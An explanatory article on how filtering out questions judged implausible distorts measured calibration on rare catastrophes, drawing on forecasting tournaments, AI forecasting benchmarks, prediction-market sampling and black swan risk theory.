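# How dropping scenarios judged implausible biases measured calibration on rare catastrophes

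## Calibration, rare events and the plausibility filter

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Researchers measure it by asking a person or computer program to forecast many events, then comparing the forecasts with what happens. The people who choose the questions often leave out events they consider too unlikely to be worth asking about. Any step that removes a question or scenario for this reason is a plausibility filter. Severe catastrophes are rare, so many of the questions at risk of removal are about them.

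The organisers of a large forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community wanted events that their experts placed between 10% and 90%. They avoided questions that virtually everyone would get right, and *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gives the example of whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow. Leaving that question out is sensible, since the answer will almost certainly be no, but it also means there are no forecasts of the event to score. One forecaster might have said one in a million and another one in ten thousand, and in conversation both would pass for "no". If the same daily risk persisted for a year, the lower figure would come to a chance of about 0.04% and the higher to about 3.6%, and a government would plan differently for the two.

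Public forecasting platforms also screen questions. In December 2024, the question *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously, cause …*, about death tolls from 100 to 1 million before 2050, was awaiting review at Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. Nobody could enter a forecast until a moderator approved the question, and moderators reject by default any question with a strongly negative balance of votes. Metaculus also warns writers that it may reject questions that ignore its rules on style and preparation, so a badly worded question about an ordinary election can be rejected for reasons unrelated to plausibility.

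The candidate pool consists of all the questions proposed before the filter. Sometimes the filter acts so early that absurd questions never enter the pool. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions from news articles and company reports. The agents were told to write about things that can "realistically and plausibly happen". They wrote 14,073 questions, of which 1,499 remained after later checks and the removal of duplicates. The 12,574 rejects probably include few outlandish catastrophes, because the agents were told not to write them.

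### How to measure calibration

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, starts from the usual definition of calibration, which comes from the statistician Philip Dawid. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 30% chance, then in the long run 30% of them occur. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and this was the one case in ten.

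Analysts sort forecasts into bins, such as 0% to 10% and 10% to 20%, and calculate the average forecast in each bin and the share of the events that happened. A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means that events happened more often than forecast, and a point below it means that they happened less often. Ten bins of equal width are poorly suited to checking forecasts of rare catastrophes, because they combine forecasts of 0.1% and 9% into the same point.

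Expected calibration error turns the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts:

Expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − oₖ|

N is the number of forecasts, nₖ is the number in bin k, fₖ is the average forecast in that bin, and oₖ is the share of events in that bin that happened.

Two other measures grade each forecast against its outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Analysts average both over all questions, and lower is better:

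Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log score = −(1/N) Σ ln(probability given to what happened)

Suppose a forecaster answers twenty questions. She gives ten events a 20% chance, and three of them happen. She gives the other ten a 70% chance, and seven happen. On her reliability diagram, the 20% point lies above the diagonal, because 30% of those events happened, and the 70% point lies on it. Her expected calibration error is half of 0.1 plus half of zero, or 0.05. Her Brier score is 0.215 and her log score is about 0.625.

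Good calibration is only part of being a good forecaster. Bosse and colleagues split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration is now the weighted average of the squared distances from the diagonal. Refinement measures how far the observed shares in the bins lie from the overall rate, so it is high for a forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate. For the forecaster with twenty answers, the sum is 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.215. Among the AI models that Bosse and colleagues tested, GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but its Brier score was worse (0.155 against 0.149) because it was worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, so whoever picks them determines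 part of every forecaster's score.

The Brier and log scores penalize a missed catastrophe very differently. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier penalty is 0.980 and the log penalty is 4.6. If she gives it a 0.01% chance, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.9998, while the log penalty doubles to 9.2. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers recommend log-type scoring when tail risks are the main concern. Both scores cover only the questions that forecasters were asked.

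### Where the filter operates

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people or programs assign numerical probabilities to future events and organisers score them afterwards. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, count the use of numbers as a gain in itself, because "15%" can at least be scored, while "a serious possibility" can never turn out wrong. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was unusual in asking directly about threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments).

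AI developers and government institutes face the same kind of choice when they test models. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network. The evaluation does not measure how likely that harm is.

A red-team scenario is a situation testers construct to try to bring out harmful behaviour in a model. They might give the model a task, leave a password where it should not be, and watch what the model does. When testers drop a scenario because it does not resemble real use, they apply a realism filter, which is the plausibility filter used in red-teaming.

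Both kinds of test are usually based on a threat list, a maintained collection of risk categories or threat models. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and with what result. If the list's maintainers leave out a threat, testers who work from the list will not build a test for it.

Most of these tests produce no stated probabilities, so calibration in the strict sense does not apply to them. Calibration becomes relevant when a company decides whether to release a model. If the company releases it because it judges the risk of some harm to be very low, it has made a forecast, even if it doesn't write down a number, and the tests it chose to run are part of the evidence.

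### Black swans and dismissed events

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes on probability, popularized the term "black swan" for an event that has large consequences and falls outside what people expect and model. Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Taleb's example in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) is the slaughter of a turkey, which is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, who knew the date in advance.

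In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven (2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. He divides such events into three kinds: unknown unknowns, which nobody had thought of; unknown knowns, which the analysts did not know about but other people did; and events that the analysts had on their list but judged so improbable that they did not believe they would happen. The third kind are called "dismissed events" here.

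The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven contributed, explains the difference between an unknown known and a dismissed event with the example of John, who drinks every day from a water container that one day holds poison. If he never considered poison, although others knew that it could get in, the accident is an unknown known. If a risk analysis listed several poisonous liquids but used arguments from physics to rule out the one he drinks, the accident is a dismissed event.

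An event with a low probability is not necessarily a dismissed one in this sense. Engineers have good enough statistics on extreme waves to estimate roughly how often a wave of a given height will come, and they build platforms accordingly. A wave may still be too high for a platform, but the association sets such cases apart because the knowledge behind the probability is strong. Any probability assigned to a dismissed event rests on judgement, which can be confident and wrong. Until about 1960, engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this, but they had used too little gas.

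In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, a related paper on AI safety, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that rare disasters can occur even in an unchanging world, because people can misjudge likelihoods and values.

A plausibility filter produces candidates for Aven's third kind, dismissed events, because it removes events that someone has proposed. It has no effect on unknown unknowns, which nobody has proposed, and the remedy for unknown knowns is to ask more people for proposals. Most of the events a curator dismisses will never happen, so each deletion can be reasonable, but the small probabilities add up over many deletions. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association notes that an accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on one installation has a probability of about 1 in 100 across a hundred installations. By the same arithmetic, a curator who deletes 300 questions about events that each have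 a true probability of 1% should expect about three of the events to occur. Readers of the published question list may never learn that anyone proposed these events, so they can't tell a dismissed event from an unknown known.

### Unmeasured and distorted

Two complaints about plausibility filters are easily confused, but either can be true without the other. The first is that filtering leaves calibration figures with no information about how the forecaster handles tail questions, which are questions about events whose true probability is 5% or less. The second is that filtering distorts the calibration measured on the remaining questions.

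Suppose the forecaster with twenty answers would have given 1% to each of twenty more questions, but curators removed them, and one of those events then happened. With those questions included, her diagram would have had a third point, at 1% stated and 5% observed. That might be a fivefold underestimate, or it might be bad luck, since a forecaster whose 1% was exactly right would see at least one such event in twenty about 18% of the time. Without those questions, her calibration error is still 0.05, which correctly describes the twenty answers she gave but is not a guide to her 1% forecasts.

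People disagree about whether forecasting tournaments can be used to assess extreme risks. In 2022, Taleb and several co-authors attacked superforecasting as a "masquerade" that claimed to assess such risks through sport-like contests. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that this had never been the goal, but conceded that nobody had tested whether their selection and training methods produce teams that can cope with tail risks. They also wrote that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and that neither side knows how rare events must be before it disappears. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call tournaments "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk.

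*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that forecasts of quantities such as rainfall can meet standard definitions of calibration and still be wrong about the extremes. Yes-or-no questions are a different setting, but there too, a good record at 30% and 60% does not imply a good record at 1%.

Deleting questions lowers the observed frequency in a probability group if the deleted events happened more often than the kept ones, and raises it if they happened less often. Suppose the curators delete five of the ten questions in the forecaster's 20% group because they find them far-fetched, though she does not. Three of the ten events happened. If two of those three are deleted, one of the remaining five happened, so her point moves onto the diagonal and a real error is hidden. If none of the three is deleted, three of the remaining five happened,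 and she appears to have said 20% about things that happen 60% of the time. If the deleted and kept events in each group happen equally often, the expected curve does not change. A filter that removed questions purely according to her own forecasts would empty some bins and leave the others unchanged.

Selection does shift calibration curves in practice, though the best measured case concerns timing. Lehmann simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events, and checked the record before all the deadlines had passed. Only events that had already happened were counted among those still open, so the perfect forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. In Metaculus data, 35 of 2,018 events (1.7%) had been counted early in this way, and including them raised the observed frequency for given forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. All 35 had happened, so the selection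 was about as one-sided as possible. A curator works before the outcomes are known and can't select by outcome as precisely, so a plausibility filter that removed the same share of questions should normally shift the curve less.

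## How tournaments and benchmarks choose their questions

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, applied the 10% to 90% rule in its forecasting tournaments before anyone had made a forecast. Tetlock and colleagues give three examples of events that met the rule: the possible collapse of the Assad regime in 2013, the gap between German and Spanish bond yields during fears that Greece would leave the euro, and casualties in naval clashes in the South and East China Seas in 2011.

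IARPA wanted its analysts to make better probability estimates, and people learn faster from questions that settle soon and could go either way. The organisers also avoided questions that almost nobody can get better at forecasting, such as whether the S&P 500 share index will rise or fall tomorrow. On more than 400 questions over four years, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

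This is strong evidence about events that the question writers considered uncertain, but it doesn't cover an event like the 2020 pandemic. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done differently after raising their estimate of that pandemic's probability from 1% to 10% in the autumn of 2019. A question writer would have dropped the question if they believed the 1% figure and only just kept it if they believed the 10% figure. The tournament could therefore easily have missed the kind of update its defenders use to show why forecasting matters.

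### From news article to finished question

AI forecasting benchmarks need far more questions than a human team can write. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, built a system to generate questions, and it can drop an unlikely event at many stages.

FutureSearch began with 2,000 recent news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. For each text, an AI agent proposed up to seven rough questions. The agent could search the web for ideas, but it was unlikely to ask about a danger that nobody had written about in the previous two weeks.

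The instructions for this step specified events that a good forecaster would put between 5% and 95%, and questions on which two good forecasters could differ by at least 20 percentage points. The second condition is stricter, because two forecasts that are 20 points apart must average at least 10%, so a question that every good forecaster puts below 5% can't qualify. FutureSearch had arrived at roughly the same lower limit as IARPA in a different way.

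A second agent then rewrote each rough question in precise terms. Under its instructions, a forecast between 30% and 70% was ideal, and it was encouraged to move numerical thresholds to wherever the outcome was most uncertain. This step can remove a tail question without rejecting it, by changing its threshold. One finished question is whether the US will record at least 2,000 measles cases in 2025. If the first agent had proposed 10,000 cases, the second could have lowered the number without changing the total number of questions, which was 14,073 both before and after this step.

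Next, separate agents checked whether each question was a good test of forecasting, whether its wording was unambiguous, and whether an AI agent could look up the answer. Only questions with the top grade on all three went through. For the first check, the agents again penalised events that were almost certain to happen or not to happen, and again looked for room for a 20-point disagreement. Another agent made a quick forecast for each question. Bosse and colleagues had planned to drop questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98% as trivial, but kept them because there were so few.

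The system may have filtered out unlikely events, because FutureSearch had asked for uncertain questions at three earlier points, and those instructions should have produced a shortage of extreme forecasts. It is unclear how much the quality check contributed. Bosse and colleagues report only the overall fall to 1,499 questions, without a count for each check, and a question could also fail because of a vague definition or a missing time zone.

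Some unlikely events did get through. The final set asked whether a NATO member would shoot down a crewed Russian military aircraft in its own airspace before the end of 2025, and whether Iran would formally withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agents let in others by mistake. They treated questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months as uncertain, but these almost always resolved "no". FutureSearch hired human forecasters to rate 149 of the finished questions, and they called 25 of them trivial or uninteresting. A filter based on judged probability lets in tail questions when the judgement is wrong, and in this case many of those questions concerned slow bureaucracies.

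### Questions taken from prediction markets

Other benchmarks take questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. Its original question bank held 2,060 questions from markets and forecasting sites, and 4,375 that a program generated from datasets, such as whether protests in Niger would increase by at least 10%. Karger and colleagues chose market questions with a lot of trading (high liquidity) because these tend to be better written and maintained than neglected ones. They set no limits on probability, so a heavily traded question at 2% could be included.

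The liquidity rule may still exclude some questions about unlikely events. A trader who thinks a 2% contract should be at 1% has to pay 98 cents for the opposite side to gain 2 cents, and may wait months for it, so many traders won't bother. Karger and colleagues did not measure this effect, and contracts on dramatic threats can trade heavily even at low prices.

ForecastBench also collects some very low forecasts by design, because half of its 1,000 questions combine two events and ask for the probability of each combination. If two unrelated events each have a 20% chance, the chance of both is 4%. But the models are forecasting coincidences of ordinary events, and multiplying two familiar probabilities is a different task from judging a single event that has never happened.

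*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-market questions to test whether AI models can find smaller questions whose answers would shift beliefs about a larger one. For example, after thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, the arrest of two suspects raised the market's probability that any would be returned that year from about 24% to 43%. Models that had proposed asking about an arrest scored well.

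Dai and colleagues started with 108,101 markets on Polymarket, a large prediction market, and ended with 293. Most of the losses had little to do with plausibility. For example, requiring markets to last at least 60 days cut the number from 23,111 to 3,009. But Dai and colleagues also dropped any test period in which the price stayed within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100% throughout, reasoning that the event had "effectively already resolved". They probably applied this rule in a step that reduced 492 markets to 342. That step also required a usable 30-day period, so the number of markets removed by the price rule alone is unknown.

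The explanation fits an election whose votes officials have already counted. It does not fit a market that stays at 3% for a month because traders think a war is possible but unlikely. It also sits awkwardly with the benchmark's own scoring, which measures how much information a change in price contains:

Score = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

Here p is the average price in the 24 hours before the smaller question resolves, and p′ is the average in the 24 hours after. A rise from 1% to 5% scores about 0.060, while a rise from 50% to 54%, also four percentage points, scores about 0.005. The first change is roughly 13 times as informative by this measure, but the benchmark would exclude a market that moved only between 1% and 5%.

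The rule also depends on how a market's price moved during the period. It drops a market that starts at 4% and stays there, but keeps one that starts at 4% and jumps to 40%. Among markets that started low, it therefore keeps those in which the event came to look more likely. This matters little for comparing models that all face the same questions. But anyone who reused the 293 markets to check whether low starting prices were well calibrated would probably find that unlikely events happened more often than those prices implied.

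Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) kept markets with extreme prices but limited their share. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, they compared five ways of organising AI agents, such as having them debate or work in sequence, with the same model throughout. They selected 100 Polymarket markets, spread roughly evenly over ten price bands from 0–10% to 90–100%. Sampling without this step yields mostly extreme prices, where they report that all five arrangements agree to within one or two percentage points, too little difference for a useful comparison.

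A difference of one or two percentage points is small near 50%, but near zero it can be the difference between 1% and 3%, and an insurer would charge three times as much at the higher figure. Balancing the bands keeps some low-probability markets, but an even spread puts only about ten in the lowest band. If ten events each have a 5% chance, there is a 60% chance that none of them happens, so a forecaster's record on those ten would be mostly luck.

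### Events that never became contracts

All three groups could use a market question only if a platform had already listed it. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, examined which questions platforms listed about Africa and Latin America. Between January 2022 and November 2025, prediction markets listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations, a football tournament. They listed four directly on the civil war in Sudan and three on candidates in Nigeria's 2023 presidential election.

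A count of contracts can't show which events the platforms left out, so Adegbenro compiled a separate list of 131 civic events from election calendars and conflict datasets, and finalized it before looking for matching contracts. Fifty-two of the events had at least one matching contract.

| Type of event | Events | With at least one contract |
|---|---|---|
| National elections | 97 | 44 |
| Referendums | 17 | 2 |
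| Coups and coup attempts | 12 | 2 |
| Outbreaks of armed conflict | 3 | 2 |
| Leaders forced out irregularly | 2 | 2 |

Adegbenro expected platforms to prefer events that are easy to settle. The study scored each event from 0 to 4, based on whether events of its type recur in a standard form and whether clear evidence decides the outcome. Among listed contracts, sports and elections averaged almost 4, while security and conflict averaged 0.67.

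Before running the test on the 131 events, Adegbenro set two conditions for success. Platforms had to list the third of events that were easiest to settle at least 20 percentage points more often than the hardest third, and the effect of the score had to be statistically significant after allowing for public attention. The gap was 10.1 points and the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05, so Adegbenro reports the test as failed. Ease of settlement may still matter, because the sample was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 35 points or more.

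Ten of the twelve coups had no contract, and so no market price to compare with the outcome. A plausibility filter could explain this, but Adegbenro measured only how easy events were to settle and how much attention they drew, not how unlikely anyone thought they were. Referendums were slightly less likely than coups to have a contract, even though governments announce them in advance. The figure for armed conflict probably overstates how many outbreaks had a market price, because a contract about a war counted as a match even if it concerned a ceasefire.

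Public attention can get a question listed even when it is hard to settle. Contracts about Venezuela drew $213.1 million in trading, much of it on possible US military action and on whether President Maduro would stay in power, and such questions are among the hardest to settle. Questions about unlikely disasters that few people are discussing don't have that advantage.

### Questions written after the event

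Researchers often test AI models on past events so that they don't have to wait for outcomes. They use questions that someone could have asked before the outcome was known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the choice of questions can give away the answers.

Questions written from old news articles lean towards "yes", because newspapers report things that happened and rarely report that something unlikely didn't happen. In one dataset that Paleka and colleagues examined, a question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. They estimate that over 90% of the dataset consists of such overly specific questions, though they call this judgement subjective. Even weak classifiers could answer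 the dataset's yes-or-no questions with more than 80% accuracy by using shortcuts.

This selection has the opposite effect to a plausibility filter. It includes very unlikely events that happened and leaves out the thousands of equally unlikely ones that did not. A forecaster who correctly gave each included event a one-in-ten-thousand chance would look badly overconfident, because the events would keep occurring. Researchers have tried to correct this by adding altered versions of the questions that resolve the other way, but Paleka and colleagues found that the resulting questions were still too specific.

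Long deadlines cause a similar problem. A dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. By early 2024 that question could have resolved only as "yes", because it could not resolve as "no" until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset had resolved early in this way. Questions about whether a catastrophe will happen by a distant date are especially exposed, since they enter such a test only if the catastrophe has already happened. Paleka and colleagues propose using only questions that could have resolved either way by the time of the test.

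### Why curators prefer uncertain questions

Curators have good reasons to leave out near-certain events. Paleka and colleagues illustrate one with a test of 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance and half about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% to all the others, and ends with a Brier score of 0.125. Another gives 5% to every rare event but has some skill on the 50% events, cutting the average score there from 0.25 to 0.15, and ends with a better overall score of about 0.099. Because perfect foresight about rare events improves the Brier score so little, a curator who wants to rank forecasters by that score gains little by including them. Adding near-certain questions also improves everyone's average, which makes scores from different tests harder to compare.

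Even when the questions are uncertain, it takes many of them to tell forecasters apart. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's balanced sample of 100 markets, the best and worst of the five arrangements differed by 0.028 in Brier score, and no pair differed significantly. They estimate that it would take about 500 markets to distinguish the worst arrangement from the others. Replacing half of the 100 markets with ones on which all five arrangements agreed would have made differences even harder to detect.

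Forecasting questions and establishing their answers also takes time and money. Karger and colleagues asked their human forecasters only 200 of ForecastBench's 1,000 questions, and left out combination questions because expert forecasters are expensive. At FutureSearch, a person with AI assistance took an average of 13 minutes to establish the answer to a question. An organiser who asks about events with a 1% chance needs a hundred questions to expect a single "yes". At that rate, checking them all would take nearly 22 hours.

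The most visible catastrophes would be much quicker to check, though. Bosse and colleagues point out that the slow cases are obscure events, such as a government office adding five names to a sanctions list, which may have happened even if the press didn't report it. If the US had attacked Greenland, everyone would have heard about it. A hundred questions about disasters on that scale would take little work to settle, and most of the expense would be paying people to think about them, as the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did.

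## What removing questions does to a calibration curve

Curators can delete most of a question list without moving any point on a forecaster's calibration curve, but deleting even a few questions can move a point a long way. We can use Bayes' rule to work out when deletions move the curve.

Write f for the forecast, Y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and K for the fact that the curators kept the question. Take all the candidates to which a forecaster gives the same f. The share that the curators keep and that also come true equals the share they keep, P(K | f), times the share of kept questions that come true, P(Y=1 | f, K). It also equals the share that come true, P(Y=1 | f), times the share of those that the curators keep, P(K | f, Y=1). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(K | f) gives:

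P(Y=1 | f, K) = P(Y=1 | f) × P(K | f, Y=1) / P(K | f)

The left side is the frequency plotted on the reliability diagram. The first term on the right is the frequency that would have been plotted if the forecaster had answered every candidate question. The rest is a correction factor, the rate at which curators keep questions whose events happen divided by the rate at which they keep questions overall. For the forecaster with twenty answers, curators kept half of her 20% group but only one of the three questions whose events happened, so the formula gives 0.3 × (1/3) / (1/2) = 0.2.

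If the factor is 1, the point does not move. This happens whenever the curators' decision is independent of the outcome among questions with the same forecast. A filter on the forecaster's own numbers meets this condition because it treats all questions with the same forecast alike. If it drops every question with a given forecast, the formula divides zero by zero and the curve has no point there. IARPA's 10% to 90% rule used experts' estimates instead of the forecasters' own, so it does not automatically meet the condition.

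A curator's choices can be related to the outcome only through what the curator knows or believes about the event. If the forecaster has already taken all of that into account, the curator's filter can't distort her calibration curve, however many questions it removes. The curve can be distorted only if the curator knows something her forecast doesn't reflect, or is systematically wrong about the event.

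There is also a limit to how far a point can move. Suppose curators delete a share d of a group in which a share p of the events happen. The frequency among the remaining questions is highest if none of the deleted events happen, and lowest if as many of them as possible do:

(p − d)/(1 − d) ≤ frequency among kept questions ≤ p/(1 − d)

The lower limit is zero if d exceeds p, and the upper limit cannot pass 1. If the curators delete a tenth of a 30% group, its point must fall between 22% and 33%. If they delete half of a 5% group, its point can fall anywhere from 0% to 10%. Plausibility filters delete mostly from the low groups, so distortion relative to the forecast can be largest at the low end of the curve. FutureSearch kept 1,499 of 14,073 questions after all its checks. At that rate, a 5% group could show any frequency up to 47%, although real curators would have to predict outcomes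 almost perfectly to get near the limit.

### Choosing questions by their outcomes

The condition fails most badly when people choose cases after seeing the outcomes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 observations of a quantity that varies around a changing average. One forecaster knew the average each time, and another, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to it. The well-informed forecaster's mean error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But when Lerch and colleagues scored only the highest 5% of the observations, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35.

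This kind of selection is common outside research. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a supermarket where nobody questions the strawberry forecasts until the shelf is empty by midday. It shows that sorting past forecasts by outcome is enough to make a calibrated forecaster look biased. Lehmann's early-resolving questions have the same problem, since they entered the data because their events had happened. Lerch and colleagues conclude that evaluators should group cases by forecast, not by outcome. A list of disasters that forecasters had called unlikely therefore can't show by itself that they underestimate disasters, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would accumulate such a list.

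### How a filter can hide an error

Suppose people propose 1,000 questions and curators keep 100. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated on those 100. She would have given each of the other 900 a probability of 0.5%, but each one's true probability is 2%. Her forecasts imply 4.5 events among the 900, while the expected number is 18.

The published curve shows no error and is undistorted because the curators deleted exactly the questions that the forecaster put at 0.5%. This could easily happen if curators and forecasters read the same news and share a sense of what is absurd. When both wrongly dismiss a scenario, the curators delete the question and the bad forecast with it.

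Even if she were asked all 1,000 questions, a summary figure would not make the problem obvious. Her expected calibration error on the full set would be 0.9 × 0.015, or 0.0135. A forecaster who said 50% about events that happen 51.35% of the time would have the same error, and few people would care. But an insurer who sold cover against the 900 events at her rate would collect only a quarter of what it paid out. The problem is almost invisible in the version of calibration error that squares the distances, where she would score 0.0002, compared with the 0.015 that Bosse and colleagues measured for GPT-5 Mini.

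Anyone who looked at the 0.5% group on its own would see the error. If her forecasts were right and the events were independent, the chance of 18 or more of the 900 events occurring would be below one in 100,000. Finding the mistake therefore requires both asking the questions and reporting the low forecasts separately.

### How a filter can create an error

Now suppose the forecaster gives 5% to each of 200 questions. Half of the events have a 1% chance and half have a 9% chance. She can't tell the two halves apart, but on average ten of the 200 events will happen, so her 5% is perfectly calibrated. How her curve changes depends on which half the curators delete.

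| What the curators delete | Expected frequency among the rest | How her 5% looks |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 of the 1% questions | 9% | Too low |
| 75 of the 1% questions and 25 of the 9% questions | 7% | Too low |
| 50 of each | 5% | Correct |
| All 100 of the 9% questions | 1% | Too high |

The formula gives the same answers. In the top row, the curators keep half the questions and nine of the ten expected events, so the frequency is 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.09.

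Removing questions therefore makes a forecaster seem to underestimate unlikely events if the curators are better than chance at spotting truly far-fetched ones, and makes her seem alarmist if they mistake real dangers for fantasies. Seeming alarmist is the worse bias for anyone who worries about catastrophes. If she treated her record as feedback, she would cut her 5% forecasts to 1%, and her estimates of the deleted dangers, already too low, would then be too low by a factor of nine.

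A single tournament would probably not reveal either distortion. Nine occurrences among the remaining 100 events would be weak evidence against her 5%, since a forecaster whose 5% was exactly right would see nine or more about 6% of the time.

An example from Paleka and colleagues shows how the same filter can affect two forecasters differently. A conclave has 100 cardinals, and forecasters estimate each one's chance of becoming pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1% and is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her 10% group has a success rate of 20%, which Paleka and colleagues use to show that calibration can penalise useful forecasts. If a curator then deletes the 95 outsiders as implausible, the informed forecaster's 10% point doesn't move, because the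 filter removed only her 0.5% forecasts. The other forecaster now appears miscalibrated, because 20% of the remaining 1% forecasts came true.

### Curators who know the true probability

Nobody knows the true probability of a real war or pandemic, so the examples above can't be checked directly against history, but simulated worlds make a check possible. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete. They paused eight games at turn 60 and played each one onward 1,000 times with different random numbers. They treated the share of replays in which an event happened as its true probability. Twenty-four AI models then read a report on each paused game and forecast what would happen next.

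Lee and colleagues sorted the questions by true probability before collecting any forecasts. On 300 tail questions, where the true probability averaged 2%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. On 750 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, every model's forecasts were too low on average, by 7 to 33 percentage points. Whether a researcher concludes that the models overestimate or underestimate probabilities would therefore depend on which of the two sets they had.

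Both results have much the same cause, which is that the models' forecasts barely followed the true probabilities. In the mid-range set, the average forecast was 26% for events whose true probability was around 9%, and only 38% for those around 91%. Forecasts that vary so little will be too high on any set chosen for low probabilities and too low on any set chosen for high ones. Models that ranked high on the mid-range questions also tended to rank low on the tail questions (rank correlation −0.70), so the choice of set affected which model looked best.

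This selection can penalise even a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the available information. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which the reports give no information about how likely an event is, so the best forecast is its average probability over all worlds. Suppose that average is 20%, but the organisers choose worlds so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the true probability, a forecaster who says 20% has an expected penalty of 1/12 + (0.2 − 0.5)², or about 0.173, while one who always says 50% has an expected penalty of about 0.083. Selecting on something the forecaster is told along with the question, such as its topic or deadline, would not have this effect.

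The mid-range set also shows how a very accurate plausibility filter would affect the measured calibration of low forecasts. The models' forecasts below 10% averaged 4.9%, while the true probabilities for those questions averaged 43.6%. The set contained no questions with a true probability of 5% or less, so a forecast of 2% could never be right. Lee and colleagues caution that these figures describe the selected questions and are not separate evidence of how the models would perform in use. They also tried reweighting the remaining questions, but weights cannot restore a range that the selection removed entirely.

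Human curators have no replays, so their filters are probably much less precise, and the distortion should be smaller. The result still complicates tests made up of tail questions. When questions are chosen because their true probabilities are low, forecasts can be too high by much more than they can be too low, so some of the apparent exaggeration comes from how the organisers chose the questions.

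### The dispute over quiz questions

Psychologists have argued about question selection in general-knowledge quizzes since the early 1990s. In a typical experiment, people decide which of two cities has more inhabitants and state their confidence, from 50% to 100%. Their average confidence usually exceeds the share of questions they get right, and researchers had attributed this overconfidence to biases in how people search their memories and weigh evidence.

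Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people judge their own knowledge well if the questions are a representative sample of some familiar class. In their account, people rely on clues that usually work. For example, among pairs of large West German cities where only one had a team in the top football league, the city with the team was larger 91% of the time. Someone who uses this clue and says "91% sure" will be well calibrated on pairs drawn at random. But if a quiz writer prefers pairs with surprising answers, the clue will fail more often and the same person will look overconfident.

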